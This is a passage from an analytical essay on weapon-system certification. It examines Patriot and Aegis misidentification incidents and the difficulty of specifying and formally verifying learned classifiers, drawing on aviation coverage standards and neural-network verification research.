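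Doubts about automatic mode went back even longer. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to tell apart. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, when the mode appeared to work well against Iraq's Scud missiles.

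More warnings came shortly before the invasion. Riggs was travelling with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait and saw its screens show friendly aircraft, and objects that did not exist, as ballistic missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

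### The clock at Dhahran

The cause of a 1991 Patriot failure was much easier to trace. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the radar was looking in the wrong place because of an error in calculating time.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by one-tenth to get seconds. In binary, one-tenth is an endless fraction, much as one-third is in decimals. The computer kept only 24 bits of it, and cutting off the rest made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095, as University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* shows. The clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds every tenth of a second. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

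100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO gives the error as 0.3433 seconds and calculates that it moved the range gate, the area of sky where the radar searches next, by 687 metres. That distance implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far more than the 137 metres reached after about 20 hours, which would already be enough for the radar to lose its target.

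Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* attributes the tracking error to an incomplete update that exposed a weakness in software about 20 years old. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. A slow clock would normally put nearly the same error in both times, and subtracting one from the other would cancel most of it. To help Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled.

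The battery was also operating outside the conditions its designers had planned for, which were a few hours at one site against aircraft and cruise missiles. Data that Israeli crews recorded from their own batteries showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours, and the Army received these figures on 11 February. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system, which took at most 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

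The Army was slow to act on the fault, but it was easy to analyse. Engineers could calculate the error for any running time and find the places in the code that needed the better conversion. GAO checked the correction by repeating the key calculations, and the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times.

### Sorting the causes

The table matches the main causes to the six assumptions and gives a judgment on whether a learned classifier would have helped.

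| Cause | Assumption affected | Would a learned classifier have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | 1. Engineers can write down the required behaviour | Probably, with enough examples of aircraft coming in to land |
| False tracks from interference | 2. Test results predict results in use | Only if developers had recordings of such tracks |
| Missing codes and radio links | 2. Test results predict results in use | Not directly |
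| Millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft | 3. Testers can bound rare failures | Only if its error rate was lower, which testers would still have to show |
| Incomplete software change at Dhahran | 4. Engineers can isolate and retest a change | No |
| Crews trained to trust the label, with little time to check it | 5. Operators can correct errors | No |
| Known test failures left uncorrected | None of the six | No |

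The Tornado's loss shows the difference between verification and validation. An engineer who compared the software with its criteria would have found that it met them, and a test with a real anti-radiation missile would probably have produced the right label. But the criteria were wrong for a war in which Iraq had a known set of missiles and friendly jets were constantly descending towards their bases. Because the criteria were explicit, the British inquiry could identify the mistake and recommend tightening them to fit the Iraqi threat.

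A classifier trained on recorded flights might have told aircraft from missiles more accurately, because it could combine many small differences between a descending Tornado and a diving missile that an engineer might not think to write down. But it could also make a similar mistake that is harder to see. Suppose nearly all the friendly aircraft in its training data answered identification queries and none of the missiles did. The classifier could learn to treat silence as strong evidence of a missile, and it might give a Tornado with a dead transponder a 98 percent chance of being one. Because the classifier has no written criteria, investigators would have to alter the track's speed, path or transponder reply and see which alterations changed the label. Fixing the mistake would require retraining the classifier, which can also change how it labels other objects.

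To train a classifier, the developers would also have needed recordings of the false tracks over Kuwait and Iraq, and Patriot units often had none. In 1991 the system had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. In 2003, according to Riggs, none of the recorders in the battalion that shot down White was working.

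However, written rules did not make every failure easy to trace. Central Command's summary did not explain why operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile, and the Defense Science Board found that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes. The Dhahran error was in one calculation that anyone could repeat, but the false tracks over Iraq apparently came from interference that investigators could not recreate from the battalion's records. Even when investigators can read the rule, they can be unable to determine why a system failed if nobody recorded what its sensors received.

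The last row of the table suggests that the list of assumptions is incomplete. Testers had found that Patriot misclassified tracks, so they evidently had enough access to discover the problem. The failure came afterwards, when someone had to correct the fault or restrict the weapon's use. Hawley found that officials commonly dismissed human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and that most were never fixed. Developers sought technical remedies for the misclassification, including more use of artificial intelligence, but the software and crew together still identified tracks unreliably.

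### What changed afterwards

The quickest effective change was to take the firing decision away from Patriot crews. After White's death the Air Force, which controlled their operations, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, had argued in the Los Angeles Times for much tighter rules of engagement if Patriot could not distinguish missiles from aircraft. The restriction protected friendly pilots but could weaken missile defence, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a crew gets permission to fire. Patriot fired no more shots in the campaign, but no more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

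British commanders recommended that every aircraft check its identification system with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links, and changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

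The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the system's labels, using cases like those of 2003, but it did not make training much longer. It also developed new software, PDB-6, to address many of the faults seen in Iraq, and tested it with a new battalion fire-control centre meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test. The Army's evaluators concluded that its standard training did not prepare operators well enough for the new software, but the request for materiel release mostly left out the human performance problems. A decade later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events did not follow the test script.

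## What did the Aegis incidents show?

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, software gave friendly jets the wrong label and the crews accepted it. Two shootdowns by Aegis cruisers complicate the obvious remedy of putting more human judgment between the software and the missile. In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, although the ship's radar was tracking the aircraft correctly. In 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after the equipment that should have identified the jet had failed. Both ships ran rules-based software, and in both cases officers decided to fire.

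### How Aegis fires

Aegis links a ship's radar and weapons to a room of consoles called the combat information center. The radar follows many objects at once, and each gets a track number. Computers combine the radar data with replies from aircraft transponders and tracks that other ships send over a data link. The crew sees the result on large wall displays and a small read-out at each console.

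Crews control the automation in Aegis through "doctrine", conditions they set in advance for the computers to act on. Public descriptions give four settings for firing. In manual, operators carry out each step of an engagement. In semi-automatic, the computers perform some of the steps for tracks that meet the conditions. In Auto SM, the computers perform most of the steps, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions unless someone stops it. Auto-Special makes the ship an operator-supervised system, and DoD Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised defence of a crewed ship from senior review.

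The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the doctrine in use on Vincennes. One rule labelled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner never reached 400 knots, so the rule did not apply to it. People labelled it hostile and worked through the firing steps by hand.

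### Iran Air Flight 655

Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai at 06:47 GMT on 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. Its radar detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet and heading for the ship. Standing orders required US crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator did so. General George Crist, the commander of US Central Command, later moved to correct that order.

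The label "F-14" came from a transponder reading. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus replied only in Mode III, but the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared on a separate panel, which read replies from one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had set it over the Airbus at the runway and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached the Mode II code to the Airbus's track, but the sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that tag on the wall display.

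The crew had chances to correct the mistake. A sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the flight's delay and the difference in time zones. Someone else told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The ship broadcast warnings on military and civil distress frequencies, but the wording did not make clear which aircraft it was calling, and Fogarty thought the Airbus pilot was probably not listening to the civil frequency during the climb.

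Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. One of the ship's guns jammed during the engagement, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks. Rogers had told his superior he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first of two missiles left 17 seconds later and hit the Airbus 21 seconds after that.

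### A climbing aircraft and a descending one

The ship's data tapes show the Airbus climbing until the missile hit. Many of the crew remembered a descent.

| Time and distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | What the crew broadcast or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:51, 29 nautical miles | 7,000 feet | A radio warning gave 7,000 feet |
| 06:52, 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | A radio warning gave 10,000 feet, but one operator recalled a descent that began between 25 and 20 miles |
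| 06:53, 15 miles | 11,000 feet | An air controller recalled 7,700 feet |
| 06:54:22, 10 miles, first launch | 12,950 feet | Two operators recalled 7,800 feet |
| 06:54:43, 8 miles, missile impact | 13,500 feet | Two operators recalled 7,000 feet |

The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, so some of the crew were reporting a climb. In the last minute, the sailor who kept the commanders informed about air tracks reported over an internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's own read-out showed it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air defence had the same information on his console but passed the report on without checking it. Rogers was watching the gunboats, and the wall displays could not show live altitude.

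Fogarty could not fully explain the error. The sailor might have swapped range and altitude, or read out only the range, which listeners mistook for altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. Some memories probably came from after the impact, because the wreckage fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds later.

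A reassigned track number may also have contributed. Vincennes first numbered the Airbus 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and Aegis correctly merged the tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British destroyer used 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending, which was true of the strike aircraft.

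Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because the link never gave 4131 to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out the simpler possibility that someone asked about the Airbus's old number, 4474, which had been reassigned to another aircraft. The tapes show that an operator at one console called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that other aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes crew later reported their target's speed as 445 knots, although the Airbus was doing about 385. The similar speeds are consistent with the crew having read the wrong aircraft's data, but do not prove it.

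### Was Fogarty right to clear the crew and the machine?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He found that Rogers was not negligent, because Rogers had acted prudently on what the crew told him. The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since a climbing aircraft could also attack. If Crowe was right, reading the display correctly might not have saved Flight 655, and the orders, the gun battle and the lack of time mattered more than the altitude error.

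Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but its design made the figure easy to miss. The leaked findings, which Time summed up in the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*, divided the blame too neatly, as the report's own recommendations show. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the wall displays and to find a way to make the transponder panel follow the selected track. Crowe wanted further work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

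David Carlson, the captain of Sides, also reached a different conclusion, judging that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. Members of his crew had identified it as an airliner. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* records the view that the track "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". These accounts weaken the claim that Rogers's conclusion was the only reasonable one. But Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, outside the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading towards Sides.

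Other objections concern what the inquiry did not pursue. The findings state that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, but the executive summary omits this, and the published opinions do not discuss whether it affected responsibility for what followed. Individuals were also treated leniently. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Another copy of the file, U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contains a memorandum instructing Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

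The crew's training also had not fully prepared them. In an exercise off the Philippines two months earlier, the Vincennes crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among normal air traffic. They relied mainly on encrypted Mode 4 replies to tell friend from enemy. Airliners do not send these replies, so the exercise did not rehearse the problem the crew faced in the Gulf. Fogarty recommended flying some target drones along airliner routes in live missile exercises.

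### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024, GMT, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air defences, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

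The Navy released its investigation a year later and summarized it in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The summary attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention faulty equipment, but the passages of the full report quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* do.

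The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed intermittently in several ways, such as displaying old replies and not matching replies with tracks from the network through which ships share radar data. The officers on watch did not know about these failures. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage during a helicopter landing and restored it only shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems too. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

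Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had also been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it went down for about three hours that evening, though it came back more than two hours before the shots. The incomplete picture mattered more because the crews had little practice working together. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had not taken part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis, and staff had not sent the air-defence plan to every unit involved.

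Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew expected IFF and Link 16 to be working, so the lack of a friendly identification seemed to be evidence that the jets were not friendly, and the captain fired. The officer supervising the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after an airman radioed, "Stop shooting at us".

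Investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it, as the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports. Working equipment would probably have identified the jets, but the faults had recurred for weeks, so a crew that knew of them had reason to distrust a missing reply.

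### People, machines and the wrong label

Patriot's software produced the false labels in 2003. On Vincennes, the crew produced the false label, although the ship's system held data that could have made them doubt it. On Gettysburg, the system failed to supply a friendly label, and people drew the wrong conclusion from the missing label.

The fifth assumption behind certification, that a trained operator can recognise and correct errors, had therefore failed on Aegis long before anyone proposed adding learned classifiers. Several people stood between the radar and Rogers's firing key, and some of them introduced errors or passed them on. An extra person is a safeguard only if they check the original data, have time to do so and can make the others listen. The crew of Sides met the first two conditions but not the third.

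An automatic rule with broad enough conditions could also have shot down the Airbus, just as Patriot's broad criteria matched a descending Tornado. The incidents therefore do not show that Aegis should have fired by itself. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and that people still had to make that judgment.

### What the tapes could settle

Investigators could separate the machine's performance from the crew's because Aegis recorded defined variables. The tapes held each track's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies second by second, along with data-link messages and the buttons that operators pressed at most consoles. They show, for instance, that one officer repeatedly pressed "engage" without first making the weapon selection that the system required.

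Altitude can also be measured without Aegis, so investigators could check it against other sources. The radar measured 13,500 feet at impact. The Airbus's transponder had reported 12,900 feet moments earlier, and the crew of Sides had seen it climb. This evidence overturned the Pentagon's first account. Crowe had described a diving aircraft outside its normal air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

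But the record had two gaps. Technicians could not extract data from the display consoles of Rogers and his closest advisers, so nobody could establish which track Rogers had selected. The list of recorded voice circuits also omits the internal one over which the crew reported the descent. Investigators had the radar measurements, but they had to rely on people's memories of what was said over that circuit.

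### What a log of a learned classifier would add

Suppose the airbase battery's learned classifier identifies a friendly aircraft as a missile with 98 percent confidence, and the battery shoots it down. If the system had logged the classifier's inputs, scores and weights, investigators could rerun the classifier with the same weights and inputs and check whether the scores matched. A different result would point to a fault in the surrounding software or hardware. They could also check whether the radar had supplied a wrong speed and whether the score had passed the firing threshold. They could repeat the run thousands of times with small changes to the inputs. No one could run such tests on the sailor on Vincennes, whose error remains partly unexplained.

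The same log would say much less about why the classifier gave that score. Take a toy classifier that subtracts altitude from speed, both on an invented scale, replaces any negative result with zero and doubles what is left:

missile score = 2 × max(0, speed − altitude)

For a track with speed 3 and altitude 1, the score is 4, and lowering the altitude by 1 raises it to 6. For a track with speed 1 and altitude 3, the same weights give a score of 0, and lowering the altitude by 1 changes nothing. An investigator can work this out by hand for one such unit, but not for a full classifier, where the effect of each input depends on many others.

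The log would not show whether 98 percent was a reasonable score. Investigators could check a reported altitude against a second instrument's reading, but no instrument measures how much a track resembles a missile. They would need the classifier's test results to judge the score, and its training data to find out whether it had been trained on aircraft like this one.

A useful accident record for the battery would therefore have to include the raw radar data, what each screen displayed, what the operators did and what they said on internal circuits, as well as the classifier's log. Raw radar data can take up a lot of storage, so designers must decide before an accident how much to keep. The classifier's weights are easier to keep because one copy per version is enough. But if developers retrain the classifier after the shootdown and overwrite the old weights, nobody can rerun the version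 used in the shootdown.

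## Can a learned component be specified and verified like a rule?

Certification assumes that engineers can write down what a weapon must do and then check that it does so. For software that follows rules, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and measure how much of the code those tests run. Civil aviation uses a detailed version of this method. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains it for the most critical aircraft software.

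### Seven tests for a rule

The invented rule for the airbase battery labels a track a missile if its speed is above 250 metres per second, its altitude is below 500 metres and its heading is within 10 degrees of the base. The requirements document would give each condition its own number, and the same number would appear beside the matching code and tests. A reviewer can then use the numbers to find requirements that have no code, which means a function is missing, and code that has no requirement, which means the software may do something nobody asked for.

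The number of combinations to test doubles with every condition added. Some aircraft software contains single expressions with 36 or more conditions. Thirty-six conditions have about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 per second. For its most critical software, aviation therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a rule joins *n* conditions with "and", *n* + 1 tests are enough. One test makes every condition true, and each of the other tests makes a different condition false while the rest stay true.

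Four tests would meet that standard for the battery's rule. Hayhurst and colleagues also recommend testing just above, just below and exactly at each threshold, which brings the total to seven.

| Test | Speed (m/s) | Altitude (m) | Degrees off the base | Required label | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 499 | 9 | Missile | 260 typed instead of 250 |
| 2 | 249 | 499 | 9 | Not missile | "Or" typed instead of "and" |
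| 3 | 251 | 501 | 9 | Not missile | Altitude condition left out |
| 4 | 251 | 499 | 11 | Not missile | Heading condition left out |
| 5 | 250 | 499 | 9 | Not missile | "At least 250" instead of "above 250" |
| 6 | 251 | 500 | 9 | Not missile | "500 or below" instead of "below 500" |
| 7 | 251 | 499 | 10 | Missile | "Under 10" instead of "10 or under" |

Coverage measures identify code that these tests never run. Suppose a programmer left in an old branch that labels any track a missile if it does not answer an identification query. If all seven test tracks answer the query, the battery passes every test. A coverage tool would still report that the branch never ran, and engineers would have to remove or explain it. But running a line is only weak evidence that it is right. Test 1 alone runs the whole rule, and it would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

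### The same measures applied to a network

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain why neither tracing nor code coverage works well on a trained classifier. People cannot match particular weights to functions, so no line of code in an image classifier corresponds to "is a tank".

Full code coverage is easy to achieve but shows little, because nearly every input takes the same path through the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input ran all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten random inputs ran 100 percent of the code for every network in its comparison. It proposes measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34 percent of the units, so this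 measure can at least reveal that a test set is thin. But it counts units one at a time, while a label depends on how they act together. A network with 300 units, each either on or off, has up to 2^300 possible patterns. An activated unit also does not correspond to any requirement.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to satisfy the existing aviation standard for software whose failure would have minor effects. They treat the trained network as a detailed requirement, and the standard does not require checks of detailed requirements at that level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) addresses the next level up, where a failure would have major effects, using a network that reads airport signs. The standard does require such checks at this level, and the paper reports that tracing was practically infeasible, that no relevant measure of coverage existed for the network, and that newer European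 guidance has no corresponding objectives. Neither paper covers the most critical level, where a failure would be catastrophic, such as the battery's classifier causing the loss of a crewed aircraft. MIL-STD-882E requires code analysis for such a classifier, but engineers could find the arithmetic correct and still not know which aircraft the classifier will label as missiles.

Engineers can still verify the rest of the weapon in the ordinary way. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automated braking system in which a learned component detects pedestrians and a rules-based controller applies the brakes. Engineers can verify that the controller brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance, but the controller cannot brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

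### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof about every input in some range. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define in terms of an input *x* and a distance δ. The network is locally robust at *x* if it gives the same label to every input *x′* that meets this condition:

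largest difference between any value in *x* and the matching value in *x′* ≤ δ

For an image, δ might be 2/255, which is two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Nobody could test all the images in that range, so verification tools calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit can take.

The toy classifier in the previous section shows how. Its missile score is 2 × max(0, speed − altitude). Suppose speed can lie anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 and altitude anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5:

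lowest difference = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1

highest difference = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3

Both values are positive, so the max function leaves them unchanged, and doubling them gives a score between 2 and 6. If the classifier labels a track a missile whenever the score is above 1, these bounds prove that every track in the range gets that label. In a larger network, the tool passes the bounds from one layer to the next.

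The bounds loosen along the way because the calculation ignores that units share inputs. For example, suppose a score adds max(0, *x*) to max(0, −*x*), where *x* is between −1 and 1. Each part can reach 1, so the calculated limit is 2. But the two parts are never positive together, so the true limit is 1. A tool can't use the calculated limit to prove that the score stays below 1.5, so it splits the range at zero. One part is always zero in each half, so the calculated limit falls to 1 and the proof succeeds.

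In the worst case, splitting requires 2^*n* separate calculations for a network with *n* such units. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Better tools have made many proofs practical, but according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), hard properties often still can't be proved with a reasonable amount of computation.

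### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 tools

The best-known early success in verifying learned components came in 2017, with 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Developers were considering the networks as a replacement for a lookup table because they needed less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and gives one of five pieces of advice.

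These inputs have physical meanings, so engineers could state requirements in ordinary terms. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved two such properties on 42 networks each, in about 11 hours of computing. Proving a property about distant, slow aircraft took four and a half days on 41 networks, and the tool timed out on four more.

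One property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice, so the property as written had been too strict. In another case, the tool found an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The table gave a reference answer for any encounter, but no such table exists for pictures of tanks.

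Researchers now compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94 percent, by proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

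The 94 percent figure does not generalize to other networks, because researchers chose the problems and removed the easiest ones from some sets. The kinds of problem are a better guide to what the tools can do.

| Network in the 2026 competition | What the tools try to prove | Scale of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice obeys engineers' written properties | Five inputs, with 116 seconds allowed per problem |
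| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | The label survives changes to pixels | 138 million weights, but some problems change a single pixel |
| Small vision transformers | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | About 60 percent accurate on unaltered images |
| Simplified YOLO, an object detector | At least one box still finds the object | Images of 52 by 52 pixels |
| Classifier for an indoor robot | The label survives a camera movement | Movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre |

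The tools can handle some very large networks if the permitted change is small enough, so network size is no longer the only obstacle. A seeker's view changes by much more than one brightness step as it approaches a target, and a high-definition video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels as the YOLO images.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate as the input changes they must tolerate grow. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network trained for changes of 2/255 labelled 84 percent of test images correctly, and a tool could certify 66 percent. For changes of 8/255, the same type of network labelled 57 percent correctly, and 35 percent could be certified.

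Engineers also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 94 times. Even a valid proof may not apply to the network as it runs in the weapon. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the proofs concern an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round their results. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0, while in double precision it equals 1. They built networks that detected such differences and changed their behaviour on particular computers, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. An ordinary developer would not build such a network, but an attacker in the supply chain might. A proof for a weapon would have to cover its actual software and processor.

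### A stable label can be wrong

Suppose the battery's classifier labels a friendly jet a missile, and a tool proves that no change of up to 2/255 alters the label. The proof is valid even though the label is wrong and puts the jet in danger. A classifier that labelled everything a missile would be locally robust at every input. Researchers can exclude such cases by counting only images that the classifier labels correctly, as they do for the CIFAR-10 figures. But a person must first supply the correct label for each image, and the proof then covers that image and its near copies.

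*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the lack of a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Specifications usually cover small regions around the images in a dataset instead. If the jet turns or flies into haze, many pixels can change by far more than 2/255, and the new image may lie outside all of these regions.

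A full specification would have to describe the objects to be detected. *CAMUS* (2019) considers the requirement that a car detect every pedestrian in any image. To state this formally, engineers would need to describe all images that contain pedestrians, but a program that could identify exactly those images would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and instead checks whether the whole system behaves safely in simulation.

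Other researchers write specifications that require less than full recognition. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which list the outputs that a component may produce for each true state of the world. A contract for the battery might allow the classifier to label a friendly jet 20 kilometres away "friendly" or "unknown", but never "missile". The engineers who design the firing logic would then know what they can rely on, but they would still need evidence that the classifier meets the contract in every kind of weather they claim to cover.

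One problem set in the competition places an image generator in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The tool then tries to prove that the label stays the same for slanted versions of a digit that the generator can draw. Slanting a digit is closer to a realistic change than making small changes to pixels, but the proof does not cover anything the generator cannot draw, and the generator is itself a learned component.

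### A dataset as the specification

A common reply is that a specification can take forms other than written rules. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that conventional specification languages are poorly suited to pixels, and that other forms are acceptable if they have a formally defined meaning and software can reason with them. Developers could specify the component with a dataset, the rules for labelling it and a performance target. The battery's requirement might then limit how many friendly aircraft in version 4 of a named test set the classifier may label as missiles.

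*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) works through such a case for a car's perception system, which requires 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers check that this requirement is unambiguous, trace it to the requirements of the AI system and ask whether 10,000 images are enough to represent the intended driving conditions. Developers then use simulators to add dangerous scenes with shadows. The labelling rules need the same care, and *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) says they must define what to label and how to treat difficult cases.

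This approach restores much of what verification needs. Anyone with the dataset can rerun the test and get a clear pass or fail, and reviewers can look for gaps, such as a lack of friendly aircraft with broken transponders. But the dataset gives the right answer only for the examples it contains, and training determines how the network treats everything else. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes tracing requirements to training data. In a comment printed with the paper, a reviewer objects that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirements. The objection is sound, because training data show what developers tried to teach the network, not what it learned.

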